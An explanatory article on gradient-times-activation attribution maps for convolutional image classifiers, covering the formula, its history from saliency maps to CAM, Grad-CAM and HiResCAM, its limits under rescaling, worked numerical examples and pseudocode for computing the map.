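# Gradient-times-activation scores for spatial positions in convolutional networks

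## What the score measures and what it is computed from

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that turns an image into one number per class, such as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". Each of its hidden convolutional layers outputs a grid laid over the image, usually a coarse one, with a list of measurements in every cell. Gradient-times-activation scores estimate how much each cell raised or lowered the number for a given class. To compute them, a person picks a layer and a class, runs the image through the trained network, and multiplies each measurement by the rate at which the class number changes when that measurement changes. A cell's score is the sum of the products within it.

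The score measures how much the features a hidden layer detects at a position matter to the classification, rather than the raw colours there. Olah and colleagues, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), gave the example of a photograph of a Labrador. Because a pixel's colour means little apart from its neighbours, they asked whether the "floppy ear" that a layer had detected at that position mattered to the classification.

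### Layers, channels and positions

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, each a table of learned weights, across its input. At each place, a filter multiplies the numbers it covers by the same weights and adds up the results, so a filter that responds to vertical edges responds to them wherever they occur. Each filter is a *channel*, and its outputs over the whole grid form a feature map. The stacked feature maps form a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth equal to the number of channels. Each number in the block is an *activation*, written $a_{ijk}$ for row $i$, column $j$ and channel $k$. A *position* is one cell $(i,j)$ of the grid, with all its channels.

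A course handout from TU Delft (2022) gives the sizes for a toy network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. A layer with 12 filters produces a 32 × 32 × 12 block of numbers. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero, without changing the block's size. A pooling layer shrinks the block to 16 × 16 × 12 by replacing each small window with one number, commonly its maximum (max pooling) or its mean. The last layer is fully connected, which means that each output is computed from every number in the block before it. Its ten outputs are the class scores.

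Convolution and pooling preserve the two-dimensional layout of the image (Li, Adeli and colleagues, Stanford lectures, 2025). A map is possible because the top left cell of a hidden grid still corresponds to the top left of the image. A fully connected layer mixes all the positions, so its outputs don't correspond to particular locations in the image.

The *class score* $S$ is the network's output for one class before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the raw score for generating artificial images that maximise a class. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so a method that uses the probability may end up describing those other classes. They tried both and got less prominent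 results with the probability. The same reasoning applies to maps, and most later work in this line also starts from the raw score.

### The gradient from one backward pass

The *sensitivity* of $S$ to an activation is the partial derivative $\partial S/\partial a_{ijk}$, which measures how fast $S$ changes when that activation changes slightly and the rest of its layer stays fixed. The derivatives for all activations in the block form the gradient, which has the same height, width and depth as the block.

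Software finds the gradient by working backwards from $S$, one layer at a time, with the chain rule. Simonyan and colleagues wrote out what happens at each kind of layer:

- At a convolution, the derivative spreads back to the inputs through the same filter weights, flipped.
- At a ReLU, it passes through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive, and becomes zero otherwise.
- At a max pooling layer, it goes entirely to the input that was the largest in its window. The other inputs in the window get nothing.

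Suppose $S$ rises by 3 for each unit of some later activation $b$, and the input to $b$ rises by 2 for each unit of $a$. The route through $b$ then adds 6 to the sensitivity of $S$ to $a$ if $b$'s ReLU is on, and nothing if it is off. An activation usually has many routes to the class score, and the score's sensitivity to that activation is the sum of their contributions. The weights are the same for every image, but the gradient varies because the image determines which ReLUs are on and which activations the max-pooling windows select.

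One backward pass computes the gradients for the whole block of activations. *Backpropagation*, the procedure people use to train networks, is a case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, contrasts this with the forward mode, which needs a separate pass for every variable. For a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels, the forward mode would need 100,352 passes, one for each activation. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), computing a full gradient takes a small multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function once, often about 4 to 5 times as much. The reverse mode needs extra memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

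### The formula

The score of position $(i,j)$ is

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{ijk}}\, a_{ijk}$$

and the grid of these scores is the map.

The activation measures how strongly channel $k$ responded at this position in the image. The sensitivity, or gradient, gives the change in class score per unit of activation, and its sign shows whether more activation raises or lowers the score. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the sign of each product comes from the gradient alone. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that a very active unit can therefore lower the class score, which a picture of the activations would never reveal.

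If a position has three channels with activations 4, 0.5 and 0 and sensitivities 0.3, −2 and 5, the products are 1.2, −1 and 0, and the position's score is their sum, 0.2. The third channel has the largest sensitivity but adds nothing to the score because its activation is 0. The other two products nearly cancel, which a reader can't tell from the score alone.

What does the 0.2 estimate? Calculus gives the change in $S$ for small changes $\delta_k$ in the activations at one position:

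$$\Delta S \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{ijk}}\, \delta_k$$

If each change brings its activation to zero, then $\delta_k = -a_{ijk}$ and the right-hand side becomes $-P_{ij}$. The position score is therefore a first-order estimate of how much the class score would fall if every channel at that position were set to zero. The method compares each activation with zero, which is called the *baseline*. The *contribution* of the position is the part of $S$ that depends on its activations having their actual values instead of zero. The estimate would be exact if $S$ were a linear function of those activations. In a real network, setting them to zero may switch later ReLUs on or off, and the gradient does not include that effect.

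$P_{ij}$ also has an exact interpretation. If all the activations at the position are multiplied by a common factor $t$, $P_{ij}$ is the rate at which $S$ changes with $t$ at $t = 1$. In the example, increasing those activations by one per cent would raise $S$ by about 0.002. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) derives the product similarly. It considers an extra layer that multiplies each channel by one, leaving the network's output unchanged, and works out how much each position would contribute to the gradient with respect to those multipliers. The exact interpretation is less interesting because hardly anyone wants to know the effect of a one per cent change. People read these maps to learn how much each position contributes to $S$, which the product only estimates.

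### How the method came about

Simonyan and colleagues applied the calculus to pixels in 2013. They approximated the class score near a given image $I_0$ by a linear function, $S(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels at $I_0$. The term $w^T I$ is a sum of gradient times pixel value, but they mapped only the size of the gradient, taking its largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. They interpreted the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most, which is a measure of sensitivity rather than contribution.

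Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just A Black Box* that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved the maps. They interpreted the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Their evidence for the improvement is weak because it was a visual comparison on small photographs. They presented the product as a rival to DeepLIFT, their own preferred method, which compares each unit with its value on a reference input.

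In the same year, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* that the basic version of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method defined without gradients, also gives gradient times activation. The method starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's portion among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the unit. An input's share is its weight times its activation, divided by the sum of these products over all the unit's inputs. For an active ReLU unit, that sum equals the unit's activation. If the unit's portion is its gradient times its activation, the activation cancels, and adding up the shares each input receives gives the gradient one layer down times the activation there. Repeating the step extends the result to every earlier layer. The proof holds for networks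 whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs and max pooling, with each bias (the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum) treated as one more input. Shrikumar and colleagues gave an equivalent proof. Both papers were mainly concerned with network inputs, but the algebra also applies to hidden layers.

Meanwhile a separate line of work had arrived at hidden layers without any calculus. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks in which the last convolutional layer leads to global average pooling (one number per channel for the whole grid) and then to a single layer of class weights. In their notation the pooling is a plain sum, and they set the bias to zero, so the class score is

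$$S = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} a_{ijk} = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k\, a_{ijk}$$

Swapping the order of the sums gives each position a share, $\sum_k w_k a_{ijk}$, and the shares add up to $S$. In such a network, $w_k$ is the gradient of $S$ with respect to $a_{ijk}$, so CAM is gradient times activation. If the pooling averages instead of summing, the gradient is $w_k$ divided by the number of positions, which rescales the map without changing its pattern.

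Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With five guesses per image, their modified GoogLeNet (a classifier from 2014) got the class or the box wrong on 43.0% of validation images, compared with 50.6% for pixel gradients on the ordinary GoogLeNet. The modified network's finer final grid, 14 × 14 instead of 7 × 7, may account for some of the gap. The test measures how well the maps locate objects, which is different from locating what the network used.

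CAM works only for that one architecture. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell, Das and colleagues, 2016) removed the restriction by replacing the class weights with gradients, which it averages over all positions in each channel before multiplying. It became the standard map of this family. Olah and colleagues kept the gradient at each position separate, multiplied it by the activations in GoogLeNet's hidden layers, and built interactive displays from the results. They wrote that almost any other attribution technique could take its place and that none was clearly right.

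### One product, several names

Olah and colleagues described their method as "linear approximation". Rebuffi and colleagues use that name for the sum over channels of gradient times activation and credit it to Kindermans and colleagues, whose paper contains the mathematics but not the phrase. Rebuffi and colleagues' formula uses the gradient of the training loss, not the class score, which matters when comparing numbers. The loss falls as the score of the correct class rises, so the signs tend to be reversed, and the loss also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

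In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) called this sum *HiResCAM*, using the gradient of the raw class score. Their formula differs from the one above only in notation. They presented it as a correction to Grad-CAM and noted that at the input image it becomes gradient times input. The name is still in use. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) uses it for classifiers that classify malicious software using images of the files.

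Melander and colleagues call the product of gradient and activation *ActGrad* and define it for a single hidden unit. When they sum it, they sum over positions within a channel, which gives one number per channel and no map. They cite the Grad-CAM paper as its source, although Grad-CAM averages the gradient before multiplying it by the activation. They describe ActGrad as prone to noisy fluctuations, and for most of their analyses they used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps between a baseline and the actual input.

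## Why a large gradient is not a large contribution

The gradient of the class score with respect to an activation is a rate, measured in score per unit of activation, while a contribution is an amount of score. Multiplying the rate by a change in activation converts it into an amount. Removing an activation by setting it to zero changes it by its own value, so the gradient is multiplied by the activation. This is a better reason for the multiplication than the sharper look of the resulting maps, since some of that sharpness may just be copied from the image.

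### From the gradient to the effect of removal

Write $a$ for all the activations in the chosen layer and $S(a)$ for the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. The position score is the first-order Taylor estimate of the drop in $S$ when every channel at that position goes to zero and all the other activations stay as they are:

$$S(a) - S(a \text{ without } (i,j)) \approx P_{ij}$$

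Zeroing the position and rerunning the rest of the network measures the left-hand side, while a single backward pass computes the right-hand side. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding result for network inputs, that gradient times input is the first-order Taylor term of the change in output when the baseline is zero.

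There is also an exact formula for the drop. Shrink the activations at the position gradually, multiplying them all by a factor $t$ that goes from 1 down to 0, and add up the effect along the way:

$$S(a) - S(a \text{ without } (i,j)) = \sum_k a_{ijk} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{ijk}}(t)\, dt$$

The integral is the average gradient along the path. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives this formula for one input feature at a time. The activation is a factor outside the integral, so gradient times activation approximates only the average gradient, using the gradient at the starting point in its place. The exact formula includes the activation however nonlinear the network is, and a map of gradients alone leaves it out.

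How good is the approximation? In a network built from ReLUs and max pooling, $S$ is piecewise linear in the activations. The prediction is exact as long as the removal doesn't switch a later ReLU or change which activation wins a pooling window. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used the same expansion on the training loss and dropped the remainder, partly because computing it is expensive and partly because ReLUs encourage a small second-order term. For a class score, that second reason is weaker than it sounds. The second derivative is zero on every linear piece, and the prediction can still be badly wrong, because all of the error comes from crossing into another piece. (Deng and colleagues concede in a footnote that Taylor expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, and they appeal to a smooth substitute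 for the ReLU.)

By 2015, engineers were using this estimate in hidden layers to make networks faster rather than to explain them. In *PerforatedCNNs*, Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015) computed a convolution at only some positions and filled in the rest from their neighbours. To choose the positions, they estimated how much the loss would change if a single activation became zero, which gave them gradient times activation. They summed the absolute values of these estimates over the channels at each position, so products with opposite signs never cancelled, and averaged over the training images because they needed one set of positions for all images. Their quantity is therefore related to $P_{ij}$ but not identical to it. Molchanov and colleagues applied the estimate to whole channels to decide which ones to delete. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) repeats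 the derivation for a single activation and calls the absolute value of the product "actgrad", which is different from the signed ActGrad of Melander and colleagues.

### A linear case

Suppose that only two activations affect the class score: $a_p$, at position $p$, and $a_q$, at position $q$ and in a different channel. Let

$$S = 3a_p + 0.5a_q, \qquad a_p = 0, \quad a_q = 8$$

The class score is 4. The sensitivities are 3 and 0.5, so a gradient map ranks $p$ well above $q$. The contributions are $3 \times 0 = 0$ and $0.5 \times 8 = 4$, so all of the score came from $q$. Because the function is linear, zeroing an activation lowers the score by exactly its contribution. Zeroing $a_q$ takes the score from 4 to 0, and zeroing $a_p$ changes nothing because it was already 0.

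Suppose the class is "tiger cat" and the channel at $p$ detects stripes, but there are no stripes at $p$. Enough stripes there to give an activation of 1 would have raised the score to 7. The gradient of 3 correctly describes how stripes at $p$ would affect the score, but it would be odd to credit $p$ with evidence that isn't in the image.

The absence of a feature can be evidence, but gradient-times-activation does not credit it to any position. If $S = 5 - 2a_r$ and $a_r = 0$, the score $S$ is high partly because the channel at $r$ did not detect its feature. The product for $r$ is still zero, and the 5 is a constant term that belongs to no position. This limitation comes from comparing each activation with zero. Using the gradient alone does not fix it, because the gradient is $-2$ whether or not the feature is present.

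The same distinction appears in linear regression. In a model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the coefficient $w_1$ is a property of the model, and $w_1x_1$ is the part of a particular prediction that came from $x_1$. Draelos and Carin use this parallel to justify HiResCAM when the last convolutional layer leads directly to one fully connected layer, because such a network ends in a regression on the activations. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* likewise describes multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value as the usual way to inspect a linear model. Unlike the coefficients alone, these products sum to the prediction minus any intercept, so they account for everything the features contributed.

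Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The second investment has the larger coefficient, so it is the better place for the next dollar. But if the person has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is \$115,000, of which \$105,000 comes from the first investment and \$10,000 from the second (the paper misprints this last figure as \$1,000). Ranking the investments by their return on an additional dollar therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by their contribution to the total, and both rankings are correct.

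### Gradient rankings depend on arbitrary units

In the linear case, the gradient at least ranked the activations by how much the network's output would change if each increased by one unit. But a ReLU network's behaviour does not determine how large a unit of each activation is.

If we multiply a channel's filter weights and bias by some $c > 0$, every activation in its feature map becomes $c$ times as large, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. If we also divide by $c$ all the weights that the next layer applies to this channel, the two factors cancel, and every later value in the network, including every class score, stays the same for every image. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) has a short proof for fully connected networks. The argument also holds with max pooling, as *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) points out, because multiplying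 several numbers by $c$ doesn't change which is largest. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends results based on this symmetry to networks with pooling and with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past some of the layers after it. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "ReLU scale orbit" for the set of all weight settings reachable by such rescalings.

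The gradient differs from one member of the family to another. Write $a' = ca$ for the rescaled activation. One unit of $a'$ is only $1/c$ units of $a$, so

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a'} = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial a'}\,a' = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}\; c\,a = \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}\,a$$

Rescaling doesn't change the product of gradient and activation. In the linear case, rescaling the channel of $a_q$ with $c = 0.1$ lowers the activation from 8 to 0.8 and raises the sensitivity from 0.5 to 5, which is now larger than the 3 at $p$. The original and rescaled networks give the same output on every image and the same contributions, 0 at $p$ and 4 at $q$, but their gradients rank $p$ and $q$ in opposite orders.

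Rescaling a channel does not affect how its gradients compare across positions, because it changes them all by the same factor. But a map needs one number per position, so building one from gradients alone requires combining channels. Suppose position 1 has gradients of 2 and 0.1 in two channels, and position 2 has gradients of 0.5 and 1. The sums are 2.1 and 1.5, so position 1 ranks first. If $c = 10$ for the first channel, the sums become 0.3 and 1.05, and position 2 ranks first. The ranking changes because the sum mixes quantities in different units, like adding a price per kilogram to a price per litre.

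This argument concerns what the gradient can mean, and it doesn't establish how unevenly training scales the channels of real networks. It also depends on the ReLU, because a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, has no such exact symmetry. The product has a different weakness, which is that it depends on where zero lies. Adding a constant to an activation and correcting the next layer's bias to compensate changes the product but not the gradient. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports identical gradient maps for two handwritten-digit networks whose inputs differed by such a shift, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. After a ReLU, zero naturally means that the unit is off, which partly justifies using it as the baseline.

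### From the size of a weight to importance

Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on its class score. They began with a linear model, $S(I) = w^TI + b$, and wrote that the magnitude of each element of $w$ defines the importance of the corresponding pixel. For a deep network, they replaced the weights with the gradient.

The second step is ordinary calculus, but the first has a problem. In a linear model, $w$ is the same for every image, so ranking pixels by the size of their weights gives the same order for a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a car and a blank frame. They wanted a ranking specific to each image, but this one can only describe the classifier. The image-specific quantity in their equation is $w_iI_i$, and they left out the $I_i$. The omission is harder to notice in a deep network because the gradient varies with the image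 as different ReLUs switch on, but the pixel's value still enters only indirectly.

A map of gradient magnitudes also omits the sign. A large negative weight on a bright pixel lowers the score, but on the map it looks the same as a large positive weight that raises it.

Their choice to use the gradient alone has some justification for pixels. All pixels share one scale, so arbitrary units are a much less serious problem than for hidden channels. They also trained the network on images centred on zero, so a pixel with a value of zero has an average colour and is not necessarily black. Multiplying by the pixel value would give a score of zero to a pixel of average colour, even if it formed part of the dog. Neither point applies well to a hidden ReLU layer, where the channels have separate scales and zero means that a detector is off.

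Their quantitative evidence was about the location of objects. They expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and used these maps to draw boxes in a 2013 ImageNet competition. They modelled the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in the map and the background's from the bottom 30%, then used a segmentation program to separate the two. The right class and box were missing from their five guesses on 46.4% of test images, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on boxes. That is respectable for a network trained without boxes, and it is good evidence that gradients carry information about where objects are. They didn't measure how much of the score each pixel supplied, so the result is not evidence about that.

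### Sensitivity analysis and decomposition

Researchers who study attribution, the assignment of parts of an output to parts of an input, now treat sensitivity analysis and decomposition as separate tasks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while decomposition addresses "what makes this image a car?".

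They also show that the scores in their version of sensitivity analysis, which are squared gradients, sum to the squared length of the gradient. This measures how steep the function is at that point. The scores in a decomposition sum to the value of the function. In the linear case above, the squared gradients are 9 and 0.25, and their sum of 9.25 has no particular relation to the class score of 4. The products are 0 and 4, which sum to the class score.

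The product is not always a full decomposition of the output. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* distinguishes attribution methods from gradients by completeness, the requirement that the parts add up, at least approximately, to the output. Gradient times activation meets this requirement only for some functions, such as the deep ReLU networks without biases that Montavon and colleagues point to, where doubling the input doubles the output and the products sum to it exactly. In most networks, the position scores have the right units for a decomposition but may not add up to the output. Montavon and colleagues also describe the product in a way that does not depend on the total, saying that a feature is relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it.

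Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this point with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Replacing the flowers with the missing parts of the bird would raise the class score, so they expect sensitivity analysis to highlight the flowers, although flowers are no evidence of a rooster. The example conveys the idea well, but a gradient describes the effect of only small changes. Replacing the flowers with parts of a rooster is a very large change, so the flowers would not necessarily have large gradients.

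Their more informative experiment used GoogLeNet and 5,040 ImageNet photographs. They scored the pixels of each photograph and replaced 9 × 9 patches with random values, starting with the highest-scoring patches. The class score fell much faster when they ordered the patches by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) than by gradient size. In a picture of a volcano, the gradient was large even in parts of the sky. They got a similar result by deleting words from 4,154 newsgroup posts, where LRP again lowered the class score faster than gradient size did.

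I would not be right to read this as a clean test of multiplying by the activation.

The gradient maps used only magnitudes, so some of the patches they ranked highly may have lowered the class score, and destroying such patches raises it. LRP has several variants, and only the basic one equals gradient times activation in a ReLU network. Samek and Müller had also helped devise LRP. The result supports signed decomposition over gradient magnitude at the pixel level in a 2014 network.

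Papers in this literature use the same terms for different quantities, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a *local* attribution, because it describes small changes around the input, and the product a *global* one, because it covers the whole distance to the baseline. Deng, Zou and colleagues follow this usage in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021). Draelos and Carin reverse the terms, calling coefficients a global explanation because they hold for every input and products local because they concern one example. "Saliency" means the size of the gradient in Simonyan and colleagues' paper and the input value in Montavon and colleagues' tutorial. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, it means the effect of an input on the prediction, which the product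 estimates.

### When the gradient is the right quantity

For some purposes, the gradient alone is the right measure. If the activations may move by only a small total distance $\varepsilon$, the first-order change in score is at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient, and moving in the gradient's direction achieves this maximum. If only one activation may move, the best choice is the one with the largest gradient in absolute value. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial examples as an application. Someone alters an image very slightly in a direction chosen to disrupt the classification, and how much each pixel contributed beforehand does not matter.

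*Neutaint* (2019), for example, uses a neural network for taint analysis, a software security technique that traces how a program's input affects sensitive points in its execution. The aim is to find the input bytes that can influence such a point. A byte whose value is zero may have a great deal of influence, but multiplying the gradient by that value would give the byte a score of zero, so the method uses the plain gradient.

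Even this use needs care in a hidden layer, because the gradient with respect to an activation describes the effect of editing that activation directly, which may not correspond to any slight change in the image. In the linear case, the activation $a_p = 0$ has a sensitivity of 3 whether the input to its ReLU is −0.01 or −50. If the input is −50, no small change to the image is likely to switch the unit on.

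### Why activation alone also fails

If the gradient leaves out how strongly a feature is present, a picture of the activations leaves out what the network does with it. Add two more terms to the linear case:

$$S = 3a_p + 0.5a_q + 0\,a_u - 0.4a_v, \qquad a_u = 20, \quad a_v = 10$$

The strongest activation is $a_u$, which contributes nothing because the later layers give it no weight for this class. The next strongest, $a_v$, contributes −4 and cancels all the support from $a_q$. A map of activations would rank $u$ first and $v$ second, and it would look the same for every class because the activations don't depend on the class score being explained.

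Arbitrary scaling is a problem here too. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on simplifying networks, shows that rescaling ReLU units can produce any ranking of them by activation variance, provided the variances aren't zero. The same reasoning applies to ranking channels by their activations in one image, provided the activations aren't zero.

Molchanov and colleagues measured how much this matters for whole channels. They removed each channel in turn, recorded the absolute change in the loss, and compared the resulting ranking of channels with rankings from measures that need less computation. The table gives the rank correlations within layers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014) are classifiers. The bird dataset contains photographs of about 200 species, and the flower dataset about 100.

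| Network and images | Mean activation | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The product did better in every row, by a wide margin on ImageNet. Activation alone was still quite useful on the smaller datasets, perhaps because a channel that rarely responds contributes little whatever its gradient. The comparison doesn't include the gradient alone, so it supports using the product over activation but not over the gradient. It also concerns channels instead of positions, and the loss averaged over many images. At a correlation of 0.58 with the effect of real removal, as on ImageNet, individual scores can easily be wrong.

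## Computing the map step by step

The computation takes only a forward pass, a backward pass, a multiplication and a sum. Most mistakes happen before it, when choosing the number to explain, or after it, when drawing the finished grid.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose a layer and a *scalar*, the single number that the map will explain. The scalar is usually the score of the class that the network predicted. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, prefers the predicted class to the correct label because people often don't have the label and because wrong predictions need explaining too. In one example, ResNet-18 (a small classifier from 2015) mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" highlighted the shark's tail, which suggests where to look for the cause of the error.

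Next, run the image through the network in evaluation mode, because some layers behave randomly during training, and keep the chosen layer's activations. Then backpropagate from the scalar to that layer and stop there, since the map doesn't need gradients for earlier layers. Multiply the activations by the gradients element by element, then sum over channels and keep the signs. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image only for display.

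```
function position_map(network, image, layer, choose_scalar):
    set network to evaluation mode
    outputs, A = forward(network, image, keep = layer)  # A: height x width x channels
    s = choose_scalar(outputs)                          # one number, e.g. outputs[class]
    G = gradient(s, with_respect_to = A)                # same shape as A
    return sum_over_channels(G * A)                     # height x width, signed

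P = position_map(network, image, layer, choose_scalar)
m = max(abs(P))
big = enlarge(P, to = size(image), method = "nearest")
overlay(image, big, colours = "blue-white-red", limits = (-m, m))
```

The activations and the gradient must come from the same point in the network. If the activations come from before a ReLU and the gradient comes from after it, a unit that is off can still have a nonzero score, because its input to the ReLU is negative instead of zero.

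A published notebook for Lucid, the software library behind *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, implements the main steps. It runs a photograph of a dog and a cat through GoogLeNet, stores the activations of a layer called mixed4d, and selects one class's pre-softmax output. It then uses TensorFlow's gradient function to compute the gradient of that output at the stored activations. Unlike the procedure above, the notebook splits the activations into six groups, each a pattern of positions combined with a pattern of channels, and sums the products over each group. Replacing the groups with the activations themselves, and summing over channels only, would give the position map. The notebook also accepts substitute gradient rules, which matter mainly for max pooling.

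Each map takes one forward and one backward pass. Several scalars for the same image can share the forward pass, but each needs its own backward pass, which can supply gradients for several layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which would take 1,000 backward passes per image by this procedure. If the chosen layer leads directly to a single fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, and Draelos and Carin point out that no backward pass is necessary.

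Grad-CAM needs the same two passes, so its running time is a fair estimate of this method's. Cai reports that Grad-CAM took 30 minutes to process ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with ResNet-50. Score-CAM, which reruns the network on a masked copy of the image for every channel, took more than 32 hours.

### A 2 × 2 example

Take a layer with four positions and two channels. The activations are

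$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the gradients of the class score with respect to them are

$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying element by element, without any matrix multiplication, gives one grid of products per channel, and adding the two grids gives the map:

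$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The position scores total 3.5.

The largest gradient, 3, is at the bottom left, but the score there is 0 because channel 2 has an activation of zero and channel 1 has a gradient of zero. At the bottom right, the activations add up to 4, which ties with the top right for the highest total, but this is the only position with a negative score because channel 1 contributes −3 and channel 2 contributes 2.

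### Class scores and later units

The class score is a sensible default for finding which positions raised or lowered the network's output for one class. One weakness is that the network's probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Oh and Noh (2025) show in *Beyond Softmax* that two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image but different class-score maps.

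Suppose the 2 × 2 layer leads directly to the class scores, so the gradients are weights. Add 1 to every weight on channel 2, for every class. The activations of channel 2 sum to 6, so every class score rises by 6 and no probability changes. The map becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top right now ranks first instead of the top left, and the negative score has disappeared.

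It is less clear how much this matters in a trained network. With the usual training loss, plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a feature's weights across all the classes, because the loss's gradients with respect to the class scores sum to zero. Training therefore doesn't tend to create such shifts, and a network that starts from small random weights probably has only small ones. Oh and Noh deal with the problem by copying the network's final part and retraining the copy to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. The resulting maps explain the copy, not the part that made the original prediction. Subtracting one class score from another avoids the problem without retraining, because the shift cancels.

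The scalar $s$ can also be the activation of a unit in a later hidden layer, and the procedure is the same. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* traces such units back to earlier layers, which can show, for example, which positions led to the detection of a floppy ear. If the unit's ReLU is off, its gradient is zero and so is the whole map. Using the unit's value before the ReLU as $s$ can then show what kept it off.

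### Why the probability's gradient vanishes

A softmax probability looks like a natural thing to explain, because it is the number that people usually see. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is

$$p = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

It depends only on the difference $D = S_1 - S_2$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dp}{dD} = \frac{e^{-D}}{(1 + e^{-D})^2} = p(1-p)$$

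and the chain rule then gives, for any activation $a$,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a} = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial a} - \frac{\partial S_2}{\partial a}\right)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. If two images have the same gradients of $D$ and the same activations, the map at $p = 0.99$ is about 25 times fainter than the map at $p = 0.5$. A probability close to 1 can hardly rise, so its gradient is tiny however strong the evidence for the class is.

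The same factor appears with any number of classes. Write $P^k$ for the class-score map of class $k$. The map for the probability of class $c$ is

$$P^{\text{prob}} = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(P^c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k P^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ sum to 1, so the bracket compares the map for class $c$ with an average of the other classes' maps that gives more weight to more probable classes. Cai proves an equivalent formula for Grad-CAM and notes that it also holds for HiResCAM.

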